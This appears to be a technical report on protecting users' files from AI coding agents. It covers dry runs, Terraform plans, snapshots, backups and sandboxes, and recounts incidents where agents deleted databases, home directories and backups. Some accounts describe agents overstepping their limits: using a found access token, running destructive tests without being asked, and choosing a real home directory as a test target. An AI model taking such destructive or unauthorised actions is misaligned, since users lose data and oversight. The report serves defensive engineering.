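Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, is a more lasting problem. Long (2026), in *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, warns that any user who can run Docker can easily get root access. This applies to the usual installation, where Docker runs as root. Illuminated Computing's programmer therefore keeps the agent out of the group that may use Docker, and calls this the biggest annoyance of the setup. Long's agents use Podman, a similar tool that can run containers without root, and work under an unprivileged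 account inside a virtual machine.

Flaws in the operating system are another way to get root. The programmer at Illuminated Computing worries that a future model might look for such flaws on its own, and now installs updates by hand more often. The worry is reasonable because GPT-6 Astra has already gone from an ordinary account to root in expert-led tests, though an agent tidying a folder has little reason to try. No setting on Ana's laptop can fully protect files from someone with root, so the copy she keeps elsewhere needs a lock that the laptop's administrator can't remove.

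## Dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. It can't block anything itself, so a person or a program has to read the report before the real command runs.

### What four tools compute

`git clean` deletes files in a project that Git does not track. Simplified Guide's *How to remove untracked files with git clean* points out that Git can't restore these files from its history, because it never stored them. According to Git's manual, the command refuses to delete anything without `-f`, unless someone has changed that default. With `-n` it makes the same search and prints the result. Suppose Ana's project contains an untracked folder, `build`, and an untracked file, `notes.txt`. The command `git clean -nd`, in which `-d` includes untracked folders, prints this:

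`Would remove build/`

`Would remove notes.txt`

The first line could stand for three files or 50,000.

`rsync` copies a folder to another place, and with `--delete` it also removes anything in the copy that the original no longer has. If Ana's photo drive isn't connected, its folder may look empty, and `rsync` would empty the backup to match. rsync's manual recommends a dry run before using `--delete`. The dry run compares the two folders, and with `-i` it lists each planned change, including which existing files `rsync` would overwrite. The manual says any difference between this list and the real run's is a bug, "barring intentional trickery and system call failures".

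`apt-get -s` works out which packages an operation would affect and prints one line per step, beginning with `Inst` for unpacking, `Conf` for configuring or `Remv` for removing. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, many commands accept `-WhatIf`, which makes them describe each action without taking it.

| Tool | Preview command | Output for one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean` | `git clean -nd` | `Would remove build/` |
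| `rsync` | `rsync -ani --delete shop/ backup/` | `*deleting build/app.js` |
| `apt-get` | `apt-get -s remove nginx` | `Remv nginx`, then the version |
| PowerShell | `Remove-Item build -Recurse -WhatIf` | `What if: Performing the operation "Remove Directory" on target "C:\shop\build".` |

Neither `rm` nor the `rmdir` command in Windows Command Prompt has a dry run option. Agents used these two commands in most of the home directory and drive deletions described above. A harness can preview `rm -r build` by running `find build`, which lists everything under the folder and, like `rm -r`, does not follow symbolic links inside it.

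### What a harness can check in the list

A harness should first replace each folder in the preview with the files inside it. It can then check the list without calling the model.

The simplest check is to compare file counts. The harness could require the agent to say how many files it expects to delete, and stop the deletion if the preview shows many more. In the September junction case, the script deleted more than seven times as many files as intended, so even a rough comparison would have caught the error if the script had printed a list first.

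The harness can also resolve any links in a path and check whether the real location is outside the project. *The blast radius principle* (2026) gives a short program for checking a path before a deletion. The program first rejects any path that is blank or contains characters such as `~`, `$`, `*` or a backslash, then resolves the path and compares it with a trusted folder. The first step would have rejected the `~/` that wiped a Mac user's home directory in December 2025. The program deletes nothing, and its author says that passing the check does not guarantee a safe deletion.

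Finally, the harness can use Git to check which of the listed files could be restored. A committed, unchanged file is easy to get back, but an untracked one may be the only copy. Projects usually keep credentials out of Git, so this check would probably have flagged `.env.old` in Qu and colleagues' example, even without any information about the file's purpose. With `git clean`, every file on the list is untracked, so the harness needs a different rule. It might allow the deletion of folders that the next build will recreate, such as `build`, and ask Ana before deleting `notes.txt`.

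### Why a preview can be wrong

An agent may preview one command and then run a different one. It could run `git clean -nd`, get a harmless list, and then run `git clean -fdx`. The added `-x` also deletes files that Git is set to ignore, which often include local settings and passwords. `git clean` also starts from the current folder, so the same command gives a different result elsewhere. Sysax's guide to `rsync` advises running the real command promptly, from the same account and with the same options except `-n`. A harness can enforce this by building the real command itself instead of letting the model retype it.

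Files can also change while Ana reads the list, because a build may finish or another agent may save its work into the folder. `apt-get` normally takes a lock to stop other programs from changing the packages while it works, but its simulation mode deliberately doesn't. Sricharoenchai, in *apt-get -s should not lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock*, asked for simulation without the lock so that people could use it without administrator rights. That suits an agent with no `sudo`, but according to APT's manual, the packages could change during the simulation, and a user who can't read all the settings may get a distorted result.

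Some tools simulate only part of what they do. `apt-get -s` lists the packages it would install but doesn't run their install scripts. In PowerShell, the author of each command has to build in support for `-WhatIf`. A script can accept the option and still start an outside program that deletes files.

Dry-run options also get less testing than the commands they imitate. In Launchpad's *apt-get can not simulate*, a developer explains that a misspelled name in the code had disabled the simulation flags for one little-used command and nobody noticed for nearly two years. `apt-get` rejected the flags, but if it had ignored them, the command would have run for real and changed the system.

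`rsync`'s `--max-delete` option is a useful second safeguard because it limits the number of deletions in the real run. With `--max-delete=100`, `rsync` skips all deletions after the hundredth and exits with an error. Even if the preview was wrong, Ana could still lose a hundred files but not the whole archive.

### Plans that the next step must follow

A stronger design saves the preview and lets the next step carry out only the actions in it. Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers and databases, does this if the user asks it to.

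Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages. `terraform plan` compares this record and the actual resources with a written description of what should exist, and lists what it would create, change or destroy. `terraform plan -out=change.tfplan` also saves the list, and `terraform apply change.tfplan` carries out only the actions in it. If the state file has changed since the plan was made, Terraform will not apply the plan. A harness can read the plan in a structured format and stop if applying it would destroy a database.

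This protection is optional. A plain `terraform apply` makes a new plan and asks for confirmation, but the `-auto-approve` flag skips that step. Applying a saved plan also skips it, because Terraform treats a saved plan as already reviewed. An agent with the right credentials could therefore save a bad plan and apply it immediately. The harness has to keep both the credentials and its copy of the plan Ana approved out of the agent's reach. The check on the state file can also miss changes that someone makes directly in the cloud.

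### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code used Terraform to destroy the systems behind DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, tells the story as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and gives more detail in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev wanted to add a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He was also using a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems.

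Claude Code ran `terraform plan`, which listed about a hundred resources to create, when Grigorev expected five or six. The preview had exposed the problem, but Claude Code was running without permission prompts and had already started `terraform apply`. Grigorev stopped it partway through.

He then told Claude to delete only the duplicates it had just created and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and mentioned it to the agent. He didn't notice when Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the nearly empty state file with the old one. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources individually. He agreed, believing Terraform still had a record of only the duplicates. The command destroyed the database, the network and the servers.

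The plan that looked wrong was to create resources, and Grigorev reacted to it. He approved the later deletion based on a description in words, and neither account mentions anyone reviewing a list of what it would destroy. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake alone had only created some unwanted duplicates.

A saved plan would probably have prevented the rest. If Claude had saved a deletion plan before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have refused to apply it afterwards because the state file no longer matched. If Claude had made the plan after unpacking, it would have listed the production database for deletion. A person might still have approved that plan without reading it, but a harness rule against destroying databases would not have depended on anyone reading it.

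The deletion also removed the database snapshots that Grigorev was relying on. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later, with a table of 1,943,200 course answers. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reviews each plan and runs it himself. He has also switched on deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's cloud. He notes that someone can still turn that protection off with a command, so it mainly guards against accidents.

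The same idea could work for ordinary files. A harness would save a list of the files to delete, with each file's inode number, size and modification time. Once Ana approved the list, a small helper program would delete those files and skip any that had changed. A file that another program added to `build` in the meantime would survive, whereas `rm -r build` would delete it. The helper must have permission to delete these files and the agent must not, or the agent could call `rm` itself.

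### The 700 GB home directory

In August 2026, Claude deleted a developer's home directory while testing a script meant to prevent such deletions. The developer describes what happened in *Bad news*, a thread posted on 26 August (Guillemot, 2026).

Guillemot's agents kept filling the disk with temporary files in `/tmp`. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would clear when the agent finished. Fable pointed out that an agent might stay open for a week and still need its files, and wrote a script to detect which agents were running. Guillemot said it felt too complicated.

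Without being asked, Fable then started a critical review of its own design. The review twice triggered a safety classifier, which switched the session to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead the clean-up to delete files elsewhere. To prevent this, it wrote a "safe" deletion script meant to work only inside `/tmp`. It tested the script by telling it to delete Guillemot's home directory, expecting it to refuse, but the script deleted the directory.

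By his account, `/tmp` was the only thing the script failed to delete, so the junk he had wanted to remove survived, along with the session logs. Many of his files were on GitHub, and he used Codex to piece together others from fragments on the disk. The 700 GB figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, which also reports a week of lost work.

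Guillemot doesn't explain the fault in the script in his thread. Tom's Hardware blames a "variable collision", presumably meaning that two parts of the script used the same variable name for different things. It also suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed. That is possible, but nobody has shown that Fable would have written a safer test, and Opus 4.8 spotted the real risk from symbolic links. A Swedish news report, *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026), gives the same sequence and also draws on Guillemot's posts.

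The choice of target mattered more than the bug. New code often fails its first test, and when a deletion guard fails, it deletes the test target. The target should therefore be something nobody minds losing. Here it also had to be outside `/tmp`, because the script was supposed to allow deletions there.

A safer test has two stages. The first is a dry run of the guard, the part of the script that decides whether to allow a deletion. The guard should be separate from the code that carries out the deletion. Opus 4.8 could then have run the guard alone on the real home directory and seen whether it returned "refuse" or "allow", with no files at risk. In the second stage, the agent can test the whole script by trying to delete a folder of dummy files, using an account that has no write access to the user's files. If the guard fails, the script deletes the dummy files and the agent has found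 a bug.

### Scripts with no preview

Guillemot's case also shows that dry runs aren't always available. An agent can write a new clean-up script in seconds, and the script will have a preview mode only if the agent builds one. A harness could require a preview mode, but the same faulty code might then produce both the preview and the deletion.

Dry runs of build steps have a similar limitation. With the `-n` option, the common build tool `make` prints the commands it would run, but a line such as `python cleanup.py` doesn't show which files the script would delete. No general method can determine this from the code alone, because it may depend on the date, a downloaded file or the output of another program. The usual alternative is to run the script on a copy of the files.

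Even an accurate preview may not help if only the model reads it. Opus 4.8 had just identified a way the clean-up could delete the wrong files, but still chose the real home directory for its test. The harness should therefore run the preview itself, check the resulting list of files, and hold the real command until the list passes or a person approves it.

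## Snapshots and backups

Previews miss some deletions, so a harness also needs a way to restore deleted files. The quickest way is a snapshot, a frozen view of a filesystem at one moment. A snapshot is normally on the same disk as the original files, so the files also need a backup, a separate copy on another disk or machine.

### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

ZFS, a filesystem for Linux and FreeBSD, divides each file into blocks and tracks them with a tree of pointers. When a program changes a block, ZFS leaves the old one in place and writes the new version to free space. It then writes new copies of the pointers above that block, up to the top of the tree. This method is called copy-on-write. Normally, ZFS then marks the old block as free.

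Suppose Ana's `/home` is a ZFS filesystem named `tank/home`, and an administrator runs this at 2 pm:

`zfs snapshot tank/home@2pm`

To take a snapshot named `2pm`, ZFS saves the current top of its tree of blocks under that name. It copies no files, so a snapshot of 200 GB takes about as long as one of 2 GB. When a later change or deletion would free a block, ZFS keeps the block if it was written before the snapshot. Ana can find her files as they were at 2 pm in `/home/.zfs/snapshot/2pm/ana`. That folder is read-only, so even root can't delete anything in it with `rm`.

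If Ana has 200 GB of files and programs overwrite 5 GB of them after a 2 pm snapshot, the disk holds 200 GB of current data and about 5 GB of old blocks. Overwriting the same 5 GB again before the next snapshot uses no more space, because no snapshot contains the version in between. But if ZFS takes a snapshot every hour and programs overwrite 5 GB every hour, a day of snapshots can hold 120 GB of old blocks.

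Hourly snapshots put up to an hour of work at risk, or half an hour on average. A harness could instead take a snapshot before each shell command. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds on Btrfs, a Linux filesystem similar to ZFS. For an agent that runs 500 commands a day, that adds up to at most 50 seconds. The bigger obstacle is that ZFS and Btrfs each use their own disk format, so, as Zhong and colleagues point out, anyone with data on another filesystem has to move it first.

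Apple's filesystem, APFS, also supports copy-on-write snapshots. Once Ana sets up Time Machine, the macOS backup program, it takes a snapshot about every hour and normally keeps it for a day. macOS deletes snapshots sooner if the disk fills up.

To maintain a shadow copy, Windows copies a block's old contents to a reserved area before a program overwrites it. Desktop versions of Windows usually make shadow copies only as part of a restore point, so the latest may be weeks old, and some computers have the feature switched off. An administrator can delete all shadow copies with `vssadmin delete shadows /all`, a command that ransomware often uses.

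### Restoring files without losing newer work

Suppose the agent deletes Ana's photos at 2:40 pm, after she has spent half an hour on her thesis. The command `zfs rollback tank/home@2pm` would bring back the photos but would also return the thesis to its 2 pm version. If newer snapshots exist, the rollback fails unless the command includes `-r`, which destroys those snapshots.

Copying only the missing photos out of the snapshot is safer. `zfs diff` lists the files created, changed, renamed or deleted since 2 pm, but doesn't show whether Ana or the agent was responsible. If the agent's project is on its own ZFS filesystem, Ana can roll back the project without touching her thesis. She should take a new snapshot before restoring anything, in case the restore goes wrong.

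### Which changes a harness's checkpoints record

Many harnesses save their own copies of files, usually called checkpoints, which work on any filesystem. Claude Code makes a checkpoint at every prompt, keeps the latest 100 in a session and normally deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Restoring one of these checkpoints generally can't undo what a shell command did. Anthropic lists other changes that they miss, including most edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

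Claude Code also skips links when it restores files. According to Anthropic's guide for agent developers, versions before 2.1.216 followed them, so rewinding a project could overwrite or delete files outside it.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has checkpoints off by default. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, once the user turns them on, the harness saves the whole project in a hidden Git repository when the user approves a tool that changes files, such as `write_file` or `replace`. Restoring a checkpoint returns every project file to its saved state, so an earlier checkpoint might bring back a file that a later `rm` deleted. But if the agent uses only shell commands, there may be no checkpoint to restore.

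Cursor's documentation says that checkpoints track the agent's changes but not the user's manual edits. It doesn't mention shell commands, and users report that they can't rely on checkpoints to undo them. In the forum thread *Delete file protection doesn't protect agent use system commands to delete files*, one user reports that an agent deleted a folder through PowerShell and a checkpoint failed to restore it. In *Lost dozens of files*, an agent had moved an app's code from the command line. When the user restored a checkpoint, Cursor deleted the moved files without putting them back in their old location. These are individual reports about older versions, but a reply in *Cursor 3* says that checkpoints work the same way in the newer version.

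*Checkpoints and /rollback*, from the AI company Nous Research, lists shell commands that trigger a checkpoint in its Hermes Agent, including `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` and `git reset`. Like a command filter, this list probably misses a Python script that deletes files. Hermes also skips files over 10 MB and folders with more than 50,000 files, and it never saves a checkpoint of the whole home directory. Checkpoints are off by default because most users never roll back and the copies take up space.

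By default, a Hermes rollback restores only files whose contents still match what the agent last wrote with its editing tools. This protects Ana's later edits, but the rollback may also skip a file that the agent changed with `sed -i`. The `--all` option restores everything, which overwrites Ana's edits.

Another harness, Docker Agent, can save the working directory at the start and end of the agent's turns, whichever tools the agent uses in between, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. It therefore doesn't need to recognise commands.

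| Harness | When it saves a copy | Can it undo shell commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | before its editing tools change a file | generally not |
| Gemini CLI | before file-changing tools run | only if an earlier checkpoint contains the file |
| Cursor | at each prompt that leads to code changes | users report failures |
| Hermes Agent | before editing tools and listed shell commands | partly |
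| Docker Agent | between turns | yes, within the working directory |

Checkpoints are useful for undoing a bad edit, but their location is another reason they aren't a backstop. Gemini CLI and Hermes keep them in hidden folders in the user's home directory, so an agent that runs `rm -rf ~/` deletes the project and the checkpoints together.

### Git as a recovery tool

Git keeps old work better than most checkpoint systems, provided that someone has committed it. A commit records the contents of the project's tracked files. Even if an agent discards the commit with `git reset --hard`, Git normally keeps it for at least 30 days, and `git reflog` can find it.

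Uncommitted edits have much less protection. *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a forum post, describes the loss of entries that a user had added to a bibliography but not committed. The user had told the agent not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on the bibliography, which replaced it with the last committed version. The new entries were gone from both Git and Cursor's history. A reply called this a known issue and suggested committing or stashing changes before giving the agent any Git-related task.

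Git also leaves out files outside the project and files excluded by its `.gitignore`, so if the only copy of `.env.old` is lost, downloading the project again from GitHub won't restore it.

The agent can also delete the commit history, which is stored in the project's `.git` folder. Ana can protect the history by sending her commits to a server. The agent might still be able to overwrite them there with a forced push, so she should set the server to reject forced pushes and branch deletions, and not give the agent a login that can change those settings.

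### Restoring running programs as well

Restoring files doesn't restore the memory of the programs using them. If Ana rolls back a database's files while the database is running, the database may write newer data from memory to the disk, leaving a mixture of old and new. Normally she would have to stop the database before the rollback and restart it afterwards.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox to restore the filesystem and the program's memory together. They designed it for agents that try one solution, then go back and try another, sometimes dozens of times in a single task. On average, about 0.005% of the filesystem's data and 12.2% of the program's memory changed between steps, so copying everything each time would be wasteful.

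DeltaBox stores file changes in a stack of layers. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To go back, it switches to the stack from that checkpoint. It saves a running program by making a paused copy, which at first shares the original's memory. To restore the program, it makes a new copy from the paused one.

The researchers tested this on recorded programming tasks. The table gives average times in milliseconds. The totals include other work, and some steps overlap.

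| Part | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Duplicating the program | 8.87 | 1.34 |
| DeltaBox in total | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| E2B, a commercial sandbox, in total | 1,072 | 424.7 |

DeltaBox makes a checkpoint while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent loses no time. Saving the files takes less than a hundredth of the time it takes to duplicate the program, which suggests that speed is not a good reason to skip saving files before a risky command.

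These results come from a modified Linux filesystem inside a virtual machine, so Ana couldn't simply switch DeltaBox on. DeltaBox also saves only the task's own files and can't reverse anything outside the sandbox. If the agent deletes rows from a remote database, rolling back the sandbox two milliseconds later won't restore them.

### Deleted files on solid-state drives

Without a snapshot or backup, people often try recovery software. It has a fair chance of working on an older hard disk, because deletion leaves a file's contents in place until something overwrites them.

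A solid-state drive has to erase a group of memory cells before it can reuse them. The operating system sends a TRIM command listing blocks no longer in use so that the drive can erase them ahead of time. Many drives then return zeros for those blocks. Windows normally sends the command as soon as a file is deleted, so the contents can become unreadable within minutes.

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes such a loss at The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, which photographs ancient stone inscriptions. The account is secondhand, based on a GitHub report. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code tried to clear a cache in a Linux system running inside Windows. A quoting error left a variable empty and turned the command into `rm -rf /*`. Linux could also access the computer's Windows drives under `/mnt`, so the deletion spread to them.

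It ran for about four minutes. Claude Code noticed and tried to stop it, but the harness's safety classifier blocked the attempts, and the project's director had to shut down the Linux system. Recovery programs could still list the deleted files' names, but the files' contents were all zeros. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites.

Ordinary recovery software can't read data once a drive returns zeros for it, even if the drive hasn't physically erased it yet. The CyberSec Guru concludes that the drive had physically erased the data in those four minutes, but it may only have been returning zeros.

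Many Linux systems send TRIM commands only once a week, which may leave a few days to recover some deleted data. The chances are better if the user stops using the disk immediately and runs the recovery software from another one. Guillemot recovered some of his files from fragments on the disk, but this kind of recovery can't be relied on.

### What survived in six incidents

The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, while the Cursor agent was working on a test version of the company's car rental software. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found a Railway access token on the user's machine and sent a request to delete the storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, so Railway's system accepted the request and deleted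 the volume immediately.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had deleted the backups along with the production data. Railway's *Backups* explains how one request could delete both. The backups are copy-on-write snapshots attached to a volume, and "wiping a volume deletes all backups." They protect against bad changes to the data but not against loss of the volume.

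Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. It recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, but writes that the deletion had only made the customer's backups "look unavailable" on the website. Whichever copy it was, PocketOS needed Railway's help to get its data back. Railway has since given deletions made through its API the same 48-hour delay that deletions on its website already had.

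In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files were recovered only because Dropbox had kept older versions where Claude couldn't reach them. The user whose photos Claude Cowork deleted reportedly recovered them from iCloud, which keeps deleted files for up to 30 days. Synchronisation alone would not have helped in either case, because it also copies deletions.

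Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* covers a Reddit post about a developer who asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup in August. According to the post, the agent decided that it had put the backup in the wrong folder and deleted that folder, which was actually the developer's Windows profile. An agent that makes backups this way can delete the copy as easily as the original.

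In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television show's finished season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup reportedly failed too, so the editors had to start again.

| Incident | What survived | Reliability of the account |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database, April | data that Railway could recover | both companies confirm the recovery |
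| Claude Cowork photos | iCloud's copies of deleted files | user's account |
| C: drive in Antigravity, July | cloud copies of most files | user's account, which changed |
| Claude Opus 5 profile, August | unclear | unverified Reddit post |
| Television edit, October | no usable backup | unverified report |
| Law professor's notes, November | older versions in Dropbox | news reports |

In the four recoveries, an outside company held the useful copy. Similarly, Amazon restored DataTalks.Club's database from a copy that the founder couldn't see. Six cases that made the news can't show how often backups work, but they suggest that the agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the copies.

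### When an agent has a reason to delete snapshots

An agent can break this rule without malice. Suppose Ana's disk is nearly full and she asks the agent to free 50 GB. It deletes 50 GB of old build files, but free space barely changes because the snapshots still hold the blocks. The agent looks for the cause, finds the snapshots and deletes them. That is a sensible solution to the problem Ana described, but it removes her protection just after a large deletion.

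On ZFS, an administrator can let an account create snapshots without letting it destroy them. The agent's harness can then take a snapshot before a risky command, while a scheduled job that runs as root removes old snapshots. If space runs low, the job should alert a person instead of leaving the agent to solve the problem.

A hold gives extra protection to a snapshot that matters:

`zfs hold keep tank/home@2pm`

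ZFS refuses to destroy a snapshot with a hold on it until someone releases the hold with `zfs release`. Root can do that, just as it can clear an immutable attribute, so a hold stops a careless clean-up but not an agent with root that releases the hold to free the space. A hold also doesn't protect the snapshot if the disk fails or someone wipes it.

### Copies that the agent cannot delete

If Ana's laptop sends its files to a backup server, the laptop needs a login for that server, and an agent running under her account may be able to read it. PocketOS lost its database through a stored token of this kind. If the server instead logs in to the laptop and collects the files, the laptop needs no login for the server. Another option, which the backup program restic supports, is a server that accepts new backups but blocks deletion of old ones.

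Write-once storage also limits what the administrator can do. Amazon S3's Object Lock feature blocks deletion of a stored version until a chosen date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still remove the lock, but in compliance mode, nobody can delete the version early except by closing the whole Amazon account. An administrator who backs up 500 GB of junk under a one-year compliance lock therefore has to pay to store it for the year.

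An external drive is cheaper, and an agent can't delete anything from it while it is unplugged. The drive is at risk whenever Ana connects it, so she should close the agent first. If she alternates between two drives, one is always unplugged.

How long Ana keeps old versions matters as much as where she keeps them. If an agent empties a file and nobody notices, every later backup contains the empty file. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed it only later. Keeping hourly copies for a day, daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year takes about 66 copies, and would still let Ana recover an old photo that she didn't notice was missing until the spring.

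The CyberSec Guru recommends keeping three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site and one offline or impossible to alter, and testing that a restore completes without errors. For a thesis, the copies could be on a laptop, an unplugged drive and locked cloud storage.

People often skip testing their backups, but a backup job can report success for months while it copies the wrong folder or saves files that nobody can open. Railway's guide to database backups recommends also exporting the data to ordinary files, partly because these are easy to test. Ana can restore a few files to an empty folder every month, open them and compare them with the originals. She should never test by restoring over the originals, because a bad backup would destroy the good copy.

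A second test checks whether the agent can delete the backup. Ana creates a dummy backup, logs in to the agent's account and tries to delete the dummy with every credential the account can read. If the deletion succeeds, she loses only the dummy and knows which permission to remove.

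## Sandboxes in coding agents and the Codex deletions of July 2026

Unlike a backup, which repairs damage afterwards, a sandbox limits what a command can damage. It restricts only the commands the agent runs, so Ana can still edit all her files while the agent can change only its project. On macOS and Linux, a harness can usually set up a sandbox without administrator rights. Codex sets one up by default, but in July 2026 it deleted files belonging to developers who had turned the sandbox off.

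### Two commands in a sandbox

Suppose the project is in `~/shop` and the agent runs these two commands:

`echo done > build.log`

`echo done > ~/notes.txt`

The first command writes a log in the project, and the second would replace the contents of Ana's notes. The harness can restrict both commands without analyzing them. For each command, it starts a small helper program that has the kernel limit writes to certain folders, typically the project and a folder for temporary files. The helper then starts the shell, and the shell and every program it launches inherit the restriction.

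For `build.log`, the kernel works out the full path, `/home/ana/shop/build.log`, and checks Ana's ordinary permissions. It then checks the sandbox's rules, finds that the project is on the list and opens the file. The notes pass the first check because Ana owns the file, but they fail the second, so the kernel refuses before the shell can empty the file. The kernel would refuse a Python script in the same way. It would also refuse a command that reached the notes through a symbolic link in the project, because it checks where the link leads.

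On macOS, the sandbox uses Seatbelt. The harness supplies a profile of rules, and the kernel checks each file request against it. Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since 2021, works similarly. As Zhong and colleagues point out, a running process can add Landlock restrictions to itself but can't remove them, so the agent can't lift them from inside. Before Linux 6.2, Landlock couldn't stop a program from emptying a file outside the list.

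Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, limits which files are visible to a command by giving the command its own set of mounts. In these mounts, the harness can make the whole disk read-only except for the project. It can also leave out a folder so that the command can neither read nor change it.

The Linux feature seccomp filters system calls, but it can't filter them by the file path in a call, so it can't apply different rules to `~/shop` and `~/Documents`. Harnesses use it alongside the other tools, mainly to block network connections.

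*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock with seccomp on Linux, and restricted tokens on Windows. A token records a program's identity and rights, which Windows compares with each file's list of permissions.

Before March 2026, according to Gadget Hacks, Codex ran commands on Windows under the user's own account with no limit on writing. By May it had a Windows sandbox with two local accounts, one without network access and one for when the user allows network access, and commands could write only to the active project. They could still read widely, so the sandbox did little to keep Ana's documents private from the agent.

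### What the main harnesses do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six harnesses, including the open-source OpenCode. The table's two middle columns cover each harness's built-in editing tools, and the last column covers shell commands.

| Harness | Edits in the project | Edits elsewhere | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks | asks | optional (Bubblewrap) |
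| Codex | allows | refuses | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks | refuses | optional (Docker) |
| Cursor | allows | allows | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | asks | refuses | optional (Bubblewrap) |

Only Codex and Cursor sandbox shell commands by default. Strict rules on built-in tools are a poor substitute because shell commands can bypass them. For example, Gemini CLI and Copilot refuse to edit files outside the project with their own tools, but an approved shell command can edit the same files unless the user has turned on the sandbox. Cursor's editing tools, by contrast, can change files that its sandboxed shell can't. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides most approval requests instead of the user.

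*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a post for OpenAI, lists Codex's three default settings. `workspace-write` limits writing to the project and any other folders the user has named. `on-request` lets the agent ask to go beyond that limit, and a third setting turns off network access.

Codex also keeps three folders inside the project read-only. One is `.git`, so the agent can't delete the project's history. The others are `.agents` and `.codex`, which hold instructions and settings that an agent could otherwise change for its next session. But even a routine `git commit` may need approval, because it has to write to `.git`.

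"Fallback" in the table means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. Some route like this is necessary because no list of folders suits every task. But it allows a command that the kernel blocked to run if it is approved, so the protection is only as good as the approver's judgment. If Ana has already approved thirty reruns that day, she may approve the one that deletes her notes. Since April 2026, Codex users have been able to leave these decisions to auto-review, which uses a second model.

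### The deletions in July

Full-access mode removes the sandbox, so commands run with all the user's rights. In mid-July 2026, three developers reported losing data to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released OpenAI model. OpenAI had warned in the model's system card that Sol went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5.

Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, said that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up. Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran what Vaughan's post calls "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Joey Kudish reported that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) says that the model allegedly went beyond the work it had been given in all three cases.

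On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said of "a handful of reports" that the deletions most commonly happened when users had turned on full-access mode and were running Codex without the sandbox or auto-review (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to redefine the `$HOME` variable as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory, which he called "an honest mistake".

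Redefining `HOME` is a normal thing to do. Many programs keep their settings in the home directory, so a programmer who wants to test a program with fresh settings often points `HOME` at an empty folder. Deleting that folder afterwards is sensible too. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the exact command, but this invented one shows how the plan can go wrong:

`HOME=/tmp/test npm test; rm -rf "$HOME"`

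In Bash, an assignment placed in front of a command applies only to that command. `npm test` runs with the temporary folder as its home, but `HOME` is still `/home/ana` when the shell runs `rm`, which deletes everything Ana owns there. The same thing can happen if a harness starts a new shell for each command, because variables the agent sets in one shell don't carry over to the next.

The earlier safeguards against empty variables don't help here. `set -u` doesn't stop the command because `HOME` has a value, and `rm` refuses to delete the root directory but not a home directory. The error isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware attributed Claude's deletion of Guillemot's home directory in August to a mix-up between variables.

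In Codex's default sandbox, the kernel would have blocked `rm` from deleting Ana's documents and photographs. But `rm` would have skipped those files and continued to `/home/ana/shop`, where the sandbox allows deletion. Ana would have kept everything outside the project, as well as the project's history in the protected `.git` folder, but she would have lost any uncommitted work.

The sandbox's default block on network access would have kept Sol from connecting to Lemos's database unless someone approved the connection. Rules about local files couldn't have protected the database because it was on another machine.

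### What OpenAI changed

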